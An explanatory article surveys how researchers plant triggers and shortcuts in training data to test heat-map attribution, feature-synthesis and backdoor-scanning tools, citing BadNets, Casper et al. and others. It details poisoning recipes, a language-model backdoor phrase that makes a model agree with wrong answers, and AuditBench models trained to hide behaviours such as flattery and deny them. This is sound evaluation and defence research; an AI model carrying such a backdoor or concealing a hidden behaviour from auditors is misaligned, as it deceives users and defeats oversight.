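# Planted trigger patterns as a test of explanation and bias-detection tools

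## What is a planted trigger, and why test explanation tools with one?

A planted trigger is a pattern that someone deliberately adds to part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns to give a particular output whenever the pattern appears. Security researchers first studied triggers as a way for an attacker to control a model. Other researchers now plant them to test explanation tools, which are methods for finding out what a model bases its outputs on. Whoever planted the trigger knows one thing the model relies on and can check whether the tool finds it.

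In *What Do You See?*, for example, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) trained an image classifier to output "tench", a freshwater fish, for any photograph with a yellow square stamped on it. Given an unstamped photograph of a harvester in a field, the classifier recognises the harvester, and a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to this output highlights the machine. When the square is added in the bottom right corner, the output changes to "tench". The square must have caused the change, because it is the only difference between the two pictures, but the heat map highlights the hay. Someone who saw only the heat map would conclude that the model mistakes hay for fish.

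### Training data, triggers and shortcuts

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It learns from training data, which consists of examples labeled with the right class. Lin and colleagues used ImageNet, which holds about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. This procedure doesn't specify which features of a picture the model should use. If every photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, included a yellow square, the square would help the model match the label as well as the fins would.

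In data poisoning, someone exploits this gap by changing part of the training data to change what the model learns. To plant the yellow square, a researcher stamps it on some of the photographs, changes their labels to "tench", and trains the model on the altered and unaltered pictures together. The square is the trigger and "tench" is the target label. The link the model learns between them is a backdoor, which many papers call a trojan.

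A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a broader idea. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define it in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* as a feature that predicts the label but has no meaningful connection to the process that produced the data. For example, a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray has no bearing on the patient's age, but if one hospital treats mostly children, a model can learn to estimate age from the tag.

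Researchers can plant shortcuts as well as triggers. To plant a shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of every child in one class, those who had not reached puberty, without changing the labels. Triggers are usually added to far fewer examples, and the labels of those examples are changed. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted patches such as a smiley emoji by altering one in every 3,000 training images. The term "planted cue" covers both shortcuts and triggers. In natural bias, by contrast, a model relies on a shortcut or a group attribute that nobody inserted on purpose. For example, Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that turned out to rely on the type of scanner. It is difficult to establish whether a planted cue resembles natural bias closely enough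 to stand in for it.

### Where backdoor research came from

Training a large network is expensive, so many people pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, asked what a dishonest trainer could do with that trust. They built a detector for American traffic signs and poisoned its training data with stop signs that carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, labelled as speed-limit signs. The finished model read about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. On ordinary signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained model. A customer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have had no reason to send it back. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took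 the note down afterwards.)

The trainer in this scenario controls everything. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few images to that data. They worked with face recognition systems, where an attacker may want to pass for somebody else, such as an employee who is allowed into a locked building. The attack success rate, which is the share of inputs from other classes that receive the target label when the trigger is present, was above 90% with around 50 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000. One of their triggers was an ordinary pair of reading glasses, and the system would recognise different people wearing them as the target person.

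These results worried people because nobody could see the backdoor from outside. Accuracy on clean data doesn't measure how a model responds to inputs missing from those data, and the model's internal numbers are hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues called for better ways to inspect neural networks, comparable to the tools programmers use to debug software. Explanation tools seemed like a possible way to do this.

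### An explanation without an answer key

Suppose a heat map for a dog classifier highlights the dog's ears. The model may have used the grass instead, even though the ears seem plausible because a person might look at them. An ordinary trained model comes with no record of what it learned to use, so there is no ground truth, or known correct answer, against which to score the heat map. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) notes that the field therefore has no generally agreed method for evaluating such explanations.

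Researchers have tried several ways around this. The most obvious is to ask people whether the explanation looks sensible, which measures how well it matches their expectations. An experiment by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, shows how unreliable people's judgments of explanations can be. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was correct. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to see roughly whether it had learned to use the picture or the caption. Finally, they showed heat maps to 50 people and asked how much the picture and the caption had each mattered to the network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about as likely to be very confident when they were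 wrong as when they were right.

Another approach scores a heat map by whether it falls inside boxes that people have drawn around the objects in a picture. A box around a dog shows where the dog is, but the model may have used other parts of the picture.

A third kind of test avoids human judgement. The tester blanks out the pixels that the heat map highlights and measures how far the model's output changes. If the pixels mattered, the output should change sharply. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that a photograph with holes in it looks unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change sharply for that reason alone. Some researchers therefore retrain the model on pictures with holes. This solves the first problem but seems to create a worse one, because the retrained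 model is no longer the model whose explanation they set out to grade.

A planted cue makes it possible to check an explanation against a known answer. Lin and colleagues argued that if a yellow square causes the output "tench", then the square's pixels are the right answer, and a computer can compare them with the heat map without human judgment. This meant that backdoors, which inspection tools were supposed to catch, could be used to calibrate those tools. Casper and colleagues applied the same idea to debugging more generally. They wrote that searching for a trojan is like searching for an unknown bug, "except the ground truth is known".

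A planted cue can serve as an answer key only if the model relies on it, so testers have to check that it does. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the networks classified cabs mainly by the picture even when every caption in the training data was correct. A tester who assumed that they used the caption would have marked correct explanations as wrong. Yang and colleagues object that, even with such a check, the test by Lin and colleagues does not guarantee that the change in output comes from the trigger alone. Casper and colleagues describe the rediscovery of trojans as one way to gain evidence about a tool, but not a sufficient measure of its value.

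### The tools under test

The best-known explanation tools are feature attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its influence on the output and usually display the scores as a heat map. For images, some calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover or alter parts of the image and record how the output changes.

Concept activation works with ideas that a person can name, such as "striped", instead of pixels. In TCAV, a method by Kim and colleagues, the user collects examples of the concept, and a simple classifier learns to separate the network's internal activity on those examples from its activity on random pictures. The classifier gives a direction inside the network that represents the concept. The TCAV score for "striped" and "zebra" is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score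 for "zebra".

Training-point ranking orders the training examples by their influence on a given prediction. A user who wonders why a model labeled a picture "tench" can look at the examples that most influenced that prediction, which would ideally be the ones with yellow squares.

In feature synthesis, an algorithm constructs an input, or a patch to paste onto one, that pushes the model towards a chosen output. A person then looks at the result and tries to recognise something in it. This method doesn't require a picture that contains the cue.

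Model scanners come from security research and are meant to determine whether a model has a backdoor at all. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), Neural Cleanse was the first to do this by reconstructing the trigger. For every label, it computes the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to inputs from all other classes. Getting a model to classify a car as a fish normally takes a large change, but a small one is enough if a yellow square triggers a backdoor to the fish label. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that the scanner then compares the sizes of these changes across all labels and treats a label whose change is far smaller than the rest as the suspected target. The procedure runs once per label, so its computing time grows with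 the number of classes.

Slice discovery searches a dataset for coherent subgroups on which a model fails, such as X-rays without a hospital tag, and leaves the user to work out why.

The most recent tests of this kind audit language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models, each trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. All 56 were also trained not to disclose the behaviour when a user asks about it. Another language model acts as investigator, questioning each model with the help of a given tool and then submitting ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The more often at least one of the ten is right, the better the tool scores. The logic is the same as in tests that plant a patch of pixels, except that the researchers plant a behaviour.

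### Marking, noticing and recovering

Finding the trigger can mean quite different things, depending on how much the tester reveals beforehand. Results that seem to contradict each other often come from tests of different difficulty.

The easiest task for a tool is to mark a cue present in the input. The tester stamps the yellow square on a photograph, runs the tool on it, and checks whether the heat map covers the square. The tester knows that there is a trigger, what it looks like and where it is. Lin and colleagues set this task, and the tool that put its heat map on the hay failed it.

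Users have more trouble noticing a cue they have not been told about. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. A heat map that marks the tag helps her only if she happens to feed in a tagged X-ray and then realises that the highlighted corner shows a defect in the model rather than an oddity of the display. If her X-rays have no tags, she can detect the problem only if the explanations of these ordinary images look suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues measure this by training two models, one that relies on the tag and one that does not, and comparing their explanations of the same untagged X-rays. The more alike the explanations are, the less reason they give her to suspect the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, in which they told only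 one of two groups about possible spurious signals.

The hardest task is to recover a trigger without any example of it. A driver whose car contains one of the poisoned sign detectors, for instance, has no photograph of the Post-it note that triggers it. As Casper and colleagues point out, a tool that analyses a dataset cannot discover a trigger that the dataset does not contain, however well it marks triggers that are there. Ordinary heat maps therefore cannot do this task, and neither can training-point ranking if the poisoned examples are unavailable. Feature synthesis and model scanners can at least attempt it, because they build candidate triggers from the model itself.

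The ordering describes how much information the user has, and tools don't necessarily score lower at every step. The boundaries between steps aren't sharp either. The engineer with no tagged X-rays almost has to recover the cue, though she could in principle get a tagged one from another hospital.

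## How is a planted cue put into training data and its effect verified?

To build such a test, a researcher chooses a cue, picks the training examples that will carry it, inserts it, changes or keeps their labels, trains the model, and checks that the model relies on the cue. The steps are the same for text and pictures. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, a small language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. To plant the backdoor, the trainer puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with whatever the user suggested. The trained model then goes along with wrong suggestions almost every time the phrase is present. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of questions correctly, so its owner would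 not notice the backdoor.

### Choosing the cue and the examples

Casper and colleagues deliberately planted triggers that people can see, although security researchers worry most about invisible ones. They were testing tools meant to help people, and a person has to be able to recognise what the tool has found.

It also helps if the cue is new to the data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in film reviews and Wikipedia comments to test tools that highlight the words behind a classifier's output. They invented the tokens (units of text) "#0" and "#1", which appeared in none of the original texts, so no original text could contradict the rule they wanted the model to learn. If they had used an ordinary word such as "not" to signal a negative review, they would have had to make sure that no positive review contained it.

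The tester also needs to know where the cue is in the picture to score a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues used three cues that each occupy a known region: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. They classify the tag and the stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible.

The share of training examples that carry the cue varies widely. Casper and colleagues altered one image in 3,000 for most of their triggers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports experiments on smaller images with 5% or 10% of the training set poisoned. Bastings and colleagues added enough altered texts to make each dataset 20% larger. They didn't tune this figure, but wanted enough altered texts to teach the model the shortcut without making it worse on ordinary ones.

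### Inserting the cue

Lin and colleagues describe the stamping of an image with a formula:

x' = (1 − M) · x + M · D

Here x is the original image, D is the pattern, M is a mask that sets where the pattern goes, and x' is the stamped image. All four are grids of the same size, and the formula applies to each pixel separately. The pattern replaces the original image where the mask is 1, the image is unchanged where the mask is 0, and values in between mix the two. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.2 in the original image and 1.0 in the pattern, a mask value of 0.25 gives 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.4, so the pattern looks like a faint overlay. For a solid square in the bottom right corner, Lin and colleagues set the mask to 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere.

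Casper and colleagues pasted patches 64 pixels wide into images 224 pixels wide, so each patch covered about 8% of the picture. Before pasting a patch, they varied its colours slightly, added random noise and blurred its edges. Without the blurring, the network might have learned to respond to the sharp outline of any pasted square, and a tool that revealed the smiley emoji inside the square would have identified the wrong cue.

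Casper and colleagues used a different method, style transfer, for four of their triggers. It redraws a whole photograph in the texture of another image, such as jaguar fur or wood grain. These triggers have no location, so they can't be used to score a heat map by position.

For four other triggers, Casper and colleagues changed only the labels, not the images. They adapted the idea from *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), which had shown that large photo collections already contain enough everyday objects in the background to serve as triggers. They used an existing object detector to find training images that already contained the chosen object, such as a fork. They chose objects that were not among the classifier's 1,000 classes.

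### Changing the labels or keeping them

There are two designs, which differ in how they handle labels. The first pairs a rare trigger with a changed label. Casper and colleagues used this design for all 12 triggers they planted in a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They drew the target labels at random and measured each trigger's attack success rate on validation images, which the model had not trained on.

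| Kind | Trigger | Works on | Target label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Patch | Clownfish | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Patch | Green star | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Patch | Strawberry | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Style | Jaguar | Any image | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Style | Elephant skin | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
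| Style | Jellybeans | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Style | Wood grain | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Natural object | Fork | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Natural object | Apple | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Natural object | Sandwich | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Natural object | Donut | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The natural objects worked far less well as triggers than the rest, although Casper and colleagues relabelled twice as many images for each of them, about one in 1,500. One likely reason is that a pasted emoji looks much the same every time, whereas forks vary in size, angle and lighting, and some are half hidden under food. The object detector may also have wrongly found forks in some of the images relabelled "cicada".

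In the second design, the cue accompanies one class and the labels stay correct. For example, Adebayo and colleagues pasted a tag onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty, one of five age groups. They did the same with knee X-rays graded for arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds.

Adding a cue to correctly labelled images is closer to how shortcuts arise in hospitals, where the tag and the diagnosis are both genuine. But when an X-ray of a child's hand has a tag and the right age-group label, the bones and the tag both predict the label, so the model could learn from the bones alone. By contrast, when a photograph of a wallet with a green star is labelled "orangutan", the model has to use the star or memorise the picture, because nothing in the wallet predicts the label.

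Zhou, Booth and colleagues showed in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that this problem arises in practice. They examined a dataset that Adebayo and co-authors had published in 2020, in which each picture showed a dog or a bird against a background matched to the animal. The dataset's creators had assumed that a correct heat map should mark only the background, because the model did well on backgrounds alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it also did well on the animals alone, so a heat map that marked the dog might have been correct.

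They address this by weakening the link between the original content and the label. For a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new label. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. If r is 0.8, an accuracy reliably above 80% shows that the model uses the cue. If r is 0.5, only the cue predicts the label. They trained 100 models to tell similar bird species apart, with r at 0.5 and cues such as a watermark or a shift in colour, and graded heat maps only on the 70% of models that got more than 95% of the test images right. This gives much stronger evidence of what the heat maps should highlight, but the task is no longer a real one because the labels are unrelated to the birds.

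Bastings and colleagues copied some of the reviews, inserted the planted tokens into the copies, and labeled each copy according to its tokens, regardless of the review's content. They then mixed the copies with the untouched reviews so that the model had to learn both the shortcut and the ordinary task.

Even a model known to use the cue can use it in an unexpected way. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A model can classify an image as negative because the top edge is empty. A heat map that marks the empty top edge is then correct, but a tester who accepts only the visible watermark would count it as an error. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat every place where a cue could appear as part of the right answer.

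### Training the model

The network is trained in the ordinary way on data that includes the poisoned examples. Gu and colleagues illustrate the goal with two networks side by side, one that classifies the traffic sign and one that detects the trigger, and a final layer that switches to the attacker's output when the trigger is present. The customer usually specifies the network's design, so a dishonest trainer can't add a second network and has to use the poisoned examples to train a single network to do both tasks.

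Researchers who plant a cue can train a new model or fine-tune a finished one, meaning they continue its training. Zhou and colleagues trained from random weights. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that already recognised the 1,000 classes, making two passes through the partly poisoned data. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. Bastings and colleagues' models lost between 0 and 0.6 points on the original test texts.

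### Checking that the model relies on the cue

Testers still use the two conditions that Gu and colleagues set for a backdoor: the model must perform normally on clean inputs, and its output must change when the trigger is present. Clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs that the model gets right, measures the first condition. The attack success rate measures the second. For language models, *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) counts an attack as successful whenever the model produces the attacker's chosen output once the trigger is inserted. Lin and colleagues call the attack success rate the misclassification rate.

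Suppose a researcher has 10,000 training photographs, 1,000 for each of ten kinds of animal. She picks 100 that don't show frogs, stamps a green star on them and changes their labels to "frog". She trains one model on the full altered set and another, for comparison, on the original set. Her test set has 2,000 new photographs, 200 of each animal.

She first runs both models on the unmodified test photographs. The comparison model gets 1,840 right, or 92%, and the poisoned model gets 1,820 right, so its clean accuracy is 91%. Then she stamps the star on the 1,800 test photographs that don't show frogs. The poisoned model labels 1,710 of them "frog", so the attack success rate is 1,710 / 1,800 = 95%. She leaves out the real frogs because a good model labels them "frog" with or without a star. Including them would give even a model that ignored the star an apparent success rate of about 10%.

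Adebayo and colleagues calculate their spurious score for planted shortcuts in nearly the same way. They take inputs without the cue that the model doesn't already assign to the cue's class, add the cue, and measure how often the output switches to that class. In the invented example, suppose the poisoned model already mistook 20 of the 1,800 unstamped photographs for frogs, and still did so once they had stars. The score would then be 1,690 / 1,780, also about 95%. The two measures differ noticeably only when a model often gives the target label by mistake without the cue.

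Adebayo and colleagues say that a model relies on a cue if it scores above 0.85 for that cue. They call a model normal only if it scores below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. Other models count as neither. This check largely answers Zhou and colleagues' objection, because a model that had learned only from the bones would not change its output when someone added a tag. The check can't show how much the tag matters when the child really is in the tagged age group, because the bones and the tag then indicate the same age group.

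### Why a low success rate undermines the test

Suppose now the model had labelled only 630 of the 1,800 stamped photographs "frog", a success rate of 35%. The researcher picks 100 stamped photographs at random and counts how often a heat map marks the star. In about 65 of them, the model gave another label, so she no longer knows whether the heat map should mark the star. The star may have had no effect, or it may have raised the model's score for "frog" too little to make that the label.

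If the star had no effect in those 65 photographs, a perfect tool would leave it unmarked there and score 35%. A bad tool that marks any bright object, whether or not the model uses it, would score 100% and rank above the perfect one.

Lin and colleagues avoided this by running the heat maps only on stamped images that the model misclassified. This restriction mattered because their success rates ranged from 36% to 100% across 36 models. The lowest rate came from an AlexNet, an older and less accurate classifier, in which they had planted eight triggers of different shapes, each with its own target label.

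This selection is possible only when the tester gives the tool a particular image. A feature synthesis tool has to build the trigger from the model itself, and if it fails, the tester can't tell whether the tool is poor or the model barely learned the trigger. Tests of backdoor detectors have a similar problem. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for language models that raises an alarm when a smaller model predicts the main model's output unusually badly. If a trigger is present but doesn't set off the backdoor, the main model behaves normally, the detector raises no alarm, and the test records a miss. With backdoors that worked almost every time, at most 0.3% of the inputs with a trigger looked like clean ones, but the problem grows when a backdoor works only some of the time.

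The natural objects that Casper and colleagues planted fall in this uncertain range. At 31% to 43% they would not pass the 0.85 cut-off, and neither would the wood-grain style at 82%. The network had clearly learned something about forks, since it would hardly ever label an ordinary picture containing a fork as a cicada by chance. But failing to find the fork is weaker evidence against a tool than failing to find the smiley emoji. This is awkward because Casper and colleagues think the natural objects may be their most realistic triggers. An ordinary classifier learns to connect forks with food in much the same way as theirs learned to connect forks with cicadas.

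### Controls

A high success rate shows that the cue changes the output, but not that planting it caused the change. A green star might make any classifier slightly more likely to answer "frog", so testers also train a matched clean model, which has the same design but is trained without the planted cue. In the invented example, if the clean model labels 18 of the 1,800 stamped photographs "frog", the star by itself accounts for at most 1 percentage point of the 95% success rate.

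As part of their method, Bastings and colleagues tested models trained with the shortcut and models trained on the original data on texts in which only the planted tokens predicted the label. The models trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7% right, while those trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Together, these results show that the model needs the tokens to do well and that nothing else in the texts predicts the label.

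A clean model is also useful for testing the tool. If a heat map marks the hospital tag just as strongly for a model that ignores tags, the mark is little evidence of what the model relies on. Denain and Steinhardt (2022) based their whole evaluation in *Auditing Visualizations* on this comparison, testing whether a tool gives different pictures for models with planted faults and for normal ones. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind from different random starting points, because even two clean models can differ by chance.

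Another control is to show the model the cue without the changed label. Casper and colleagues did this for triggers that work on only one class. For every wallet with a green star that they relabelled "orangutan", they put a green star on a picture of something else and kept its label. Without these pictures, the network could have learned that any green star means "orangutan", and explanations would have been checked against the wrong trigger, the combination of star and wallet. In one of the shortcuts that Bastings and colleagues planted, the order of "#0" and "#1" in a text determined its label. They also inserted single tokens into some of the original texts and kept the labels, so that the model couldn't treat every text containing a strange token as a special case.

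Testers can also vary the position of the cue. If the yellow square is always in the bottom right corner, the model may learn that anything unusual in that corner means "tench", and a heat map that always highlights the corner will look accurate. Random placement removes both problems but tends to make the cue harder to learn. In Lin and colleagues' models with a single target label, a square 20 pixels wide produced that label 98% to 100% of the time when it was in the corner and 82% to 99% of the time when it was placed randomly, depending on the classifier. With squares 60 pixels wide, the difference almost disappeared.

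## Do heat maps mark a planted cue that is present in the input?

Heat maps usually mark part of a planted cue, along with other things the model doesn't need. Few tools have marked the whole cue and little else, and the best tool changes from one test to the next. The results disagree partly because of how the tools compute their scores and partly because of how testers grade the tools.

### How the tools compute a score

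An image classifier gives every class a score and outputs the class with the highest one. The simplest attribution method calculates how fast the score for one class would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. This rate is the gradient, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Zhou and colleagues add up the absolute rates for red, green and blue, so a pixel stands out whether changing it would raise or lower the score.

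A pixel can strongly affect a model's score and still have a gradient of zero. Suppose the score for "tench" depends only on the brightness b of a yellow square, rising as 3b until it reaches 1 and then staying there. At full brightness (b = 1) the score is 1, and without the square it would be 0, but the gradient is 0 because dimming the square slightly doesn't change the score. Bastings and colleagues call this problem saturation. Integrated gradients, one of the methods they tested, avoids it by averaging the gradients at small steps between a baseline input, which represents missing information, and the real input. Here the gradient is 3 over the first third of the path from b = 0 to b = 1 and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1. Multiplying this by the length of the path, also 1, attributes the whole score to the square.

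Guided backpropagation sets negative signals to zero at each layer of the backward pass, which produces much sharper heat maps that can be misleading. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proved in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that in a network with random weights and one wide hidden layer, rules of this kind approximately reproduce the input image. The resemblance can't come from anything the network learned, because its weights are random. Zheng and colleagues still think that such maps show which input information a trained network uses. But if a map tends to reproduce the input, it may show a yellow square whether or not the model relies on the square.

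Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. An image network turns a picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where some pattern appears. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), which still uses maps of this family to diagnose shortcuts, gives the general formula:

heat map for class c = φ(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₖAₖ)

Each A is a feature map and each α is its weight for class c. Grad-CAM computes each weight by averaging the gradients over that map's grid. The function φ removes negative values, and the method then enlarges the result to the size of the picture. In a ResNet-50, the last grid has 7 × 7 cells for a picture 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels and the heat map is blurry. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation, so only what both maps highlight remains.

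The remaining methods alter the picture instead. Occlusion slides a blank window across it and measures how far the score drops at each position. Feature ablation divides the pixels into groups and alters one group at a time. LIME repeatedly hides random sets of segments, then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which segments were visible. If the score is about 0.9 whenever the segment with the yellow square is visible and 0.1 whenever it isn't, that segment gets a weight of about 0.8 and the others get weights near zero. SHAP methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each feature's credit is the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which the features could be added.

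Hiding parts of a picture works badly when a fragment of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. If the window covers half of the square trigger and the model still outputs "tench", the score hardly drops, so the heat map doesn't mark the hidden half as important.

### Seven methods on 36 poisoned classifiers

Lin and colleagues tested seven of these methods in 2020: gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM, occlusion, feature ablation and LIME. They poisoned 36 classifiers built on VGG-16, ResNet-50 or AlexNet. Half had a single trigger, a grey-scale square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape, each with its own target label.

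To grade a heat map, they ran an edge detector over it and drew the smallest rectangle containing all the edges. They compared this box with the box around the real trigger by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the heat map's box is 30 × 30 pixels and contains a 20 × 20 trigger, the boxes share 400 pixels and together cover 900, so the IoU is only 400/900 = 0.44, though most people would call that a successful find. A box of the right size that sits 10 pixels too far left scores even lower, at 200/600 = 0.33.

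A single stray edge can sharply lower the score because the box is drawn around all the edges the detector finds. If the trigger is in the bottom right corner of a picture 224 pixels wide and the detector also finds a faint edge at the centre, the box grows to about 112 × 112 pixels and the IoU falls to 0.03, however brightly the map marks the trigger. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one box can't handle several triggers, and stray highlights cause the same problem.

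Their second measure, the recovering rate, is more practical. They copied each original picture's pixels back into the box, ran the model on the repaired pictures, and measured the share it assigned to the true class. A high recovering rate doesn't show that a heat map is precise, because a box that covers the entire picture also removes the trigger.

The third measure, the recovering difference, is the number of pixels that still differ from the original after the repair, divided by the number of non-zero pixels in the original. Lower values are better. This table gives IoU first and the recovering rate second for four of the single-trigger models.

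| Method | VGG-16, 20 px, corner | VGG-16, 60 px, corner | ResNet-50, 20 px, corner | AlexNet, 60 px, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.98 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.66 / 0.88 | 0.28 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 / 0.63 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.40 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.63 / 0.88 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.62 / 0.82 | 0.57 / 0.69 |
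| Occlusion | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.23 / 0.55 |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 / 0.94 | 0.50 / 0.64 | 0.40 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.56 / 0.98 | 0.43 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.97 | 0.42 / 0.64 |

Grad-CAM on the ResNet-50 has the lowest IoU in its column but a perfect recovering rate. Its coarse grid explains both results. A 50 × 50 box around a 20 × 20 trigger has an IoU of only 0.16, but removing the area inside the box always removes the trigger. On VGG-16 and AlexNet, Lin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM instead highlighted only a small area inside the trigger, and the rest of the trigger still fooled the model.

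No method was best in every test. Across the 18 models with a single trigger, average IoU ranged from 0.31 for Grad-CAM to 0.51 for guided Grad-CAM. Lin and colleagues nevertheless concluded that LIME could reveal the entire trigger. LIME had the best recovering rate on 8 of these 18 models and on 14 of the 18 models with several triggers. But when the triggers differed in shape, its IoU was only 0.13 to 0.18, so its boxes fitted the triggers badly even when the repair worked. On this evidence, someone might choose LIME to disable a trigger, but they have less reason to use it to see what the trigger looks like.

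Lin and colleagues also concluded that the tools handle large triggers poorly, because the recovering difference grows with trigger size. Part of that growth comes simply from the trigger's larger area. A tool that misses half the trigger leaves 200 wrong pixels if the square is 20 pixels wide and 1,800 if it is 60 pixels wide. The recovering rate is better evidence, but the results are mixed. For corner squares on VGG-16, LIME's rate fell from 0.98 to 0.60 as the square grew from 20 to 60 pixels, but for randomly placed squares on AlexNet, the rate for plain gradients rose from 0.88 to 0.98.

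Computing time may also affect the choice. Feature ablation took more than 75 seconds on VGG-16 because it runs the model on many altered pictures. The gradient methods need only one pass.

### An edge detector as a rival

Lin and colleagues scored only poisoned models, so their results don't show whether guided backpropagation would also have outlined the square on a clean model. Casper and colleagues tested for something similar in 2023 by adding a baseline that ignores the model. They ran a simple edge detector on each picture and treated its output as a heat map. A real heat map that does no better than this baseline gives the user little information about the model.

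They ran 16 attribution methods from a standard software library on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patch triggers. For each of 100 stamped pictures, they made a grid with 1 for every trigger pixel and 0 elsewhere, and calculated its correlation with the heat map. The correlation is 1 if the map is evenly bright on the trigger and evenly dark everywhere else, and about 0 if the map and the grid are unrelated.

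Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME, feature ablation and two related methods beat it modestly on average. In total, five of the six methods that alter the picture beat the edge detector on average, compared with one of the ten that use gradients. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not beat it on average, although they had the highest average IoU on Lin and colleagues' models with a single trigger.

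The grading may explain much of this reversal. Suppose a heat map shows a thin outline, 2 pixels wide, just inside the edge of a 64 × 64 patch and is dark elsewhere. The box around the outline matches the patch exactly, so the IoU is 1. But in a picture 224 pixels wide, the correlation between the heat map and the filled patch is only about 0.34. Guided backpropagation tends to produce outlines, so a test based on boxes overrates it.

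The results for occlusion are harder to reconcile. Lin and colleagues tested it on 60-pixel squares in random places, a task similar to Casper and colleagues', and measured an IoU of 0.10 on VGG-16 and 0.11 on ResNet-50, the worst of the seven methods on both models. They explain that the occlusion window moves in fixed steps and can miss a trigger that doesn't line up with them. They also used every method's default settings and warn that other settings might work better. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion is known to struggle with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several. Both tests also depend on the model having learned the whole trigger as drawn, an assumption that Yang and colleagues question in proposing their own benchmark, BackX.

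A more lenient test gives much better scores. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) plants a white square in the corner of car pictures and checks only whether the brightest point of the heat map falls on it. On pictures with the square, it does 96% of the time for gradients and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM. On pictures without the square, the brightest point is still in that corner 92% of the time for Grad-CAM and 56% for gradients. The textbook treats this as a strength, since the map reveals the shortcut even when the square is missing. But this result also makes Grad-CAM's perfect score less impressive, because the square was always in the same corner.

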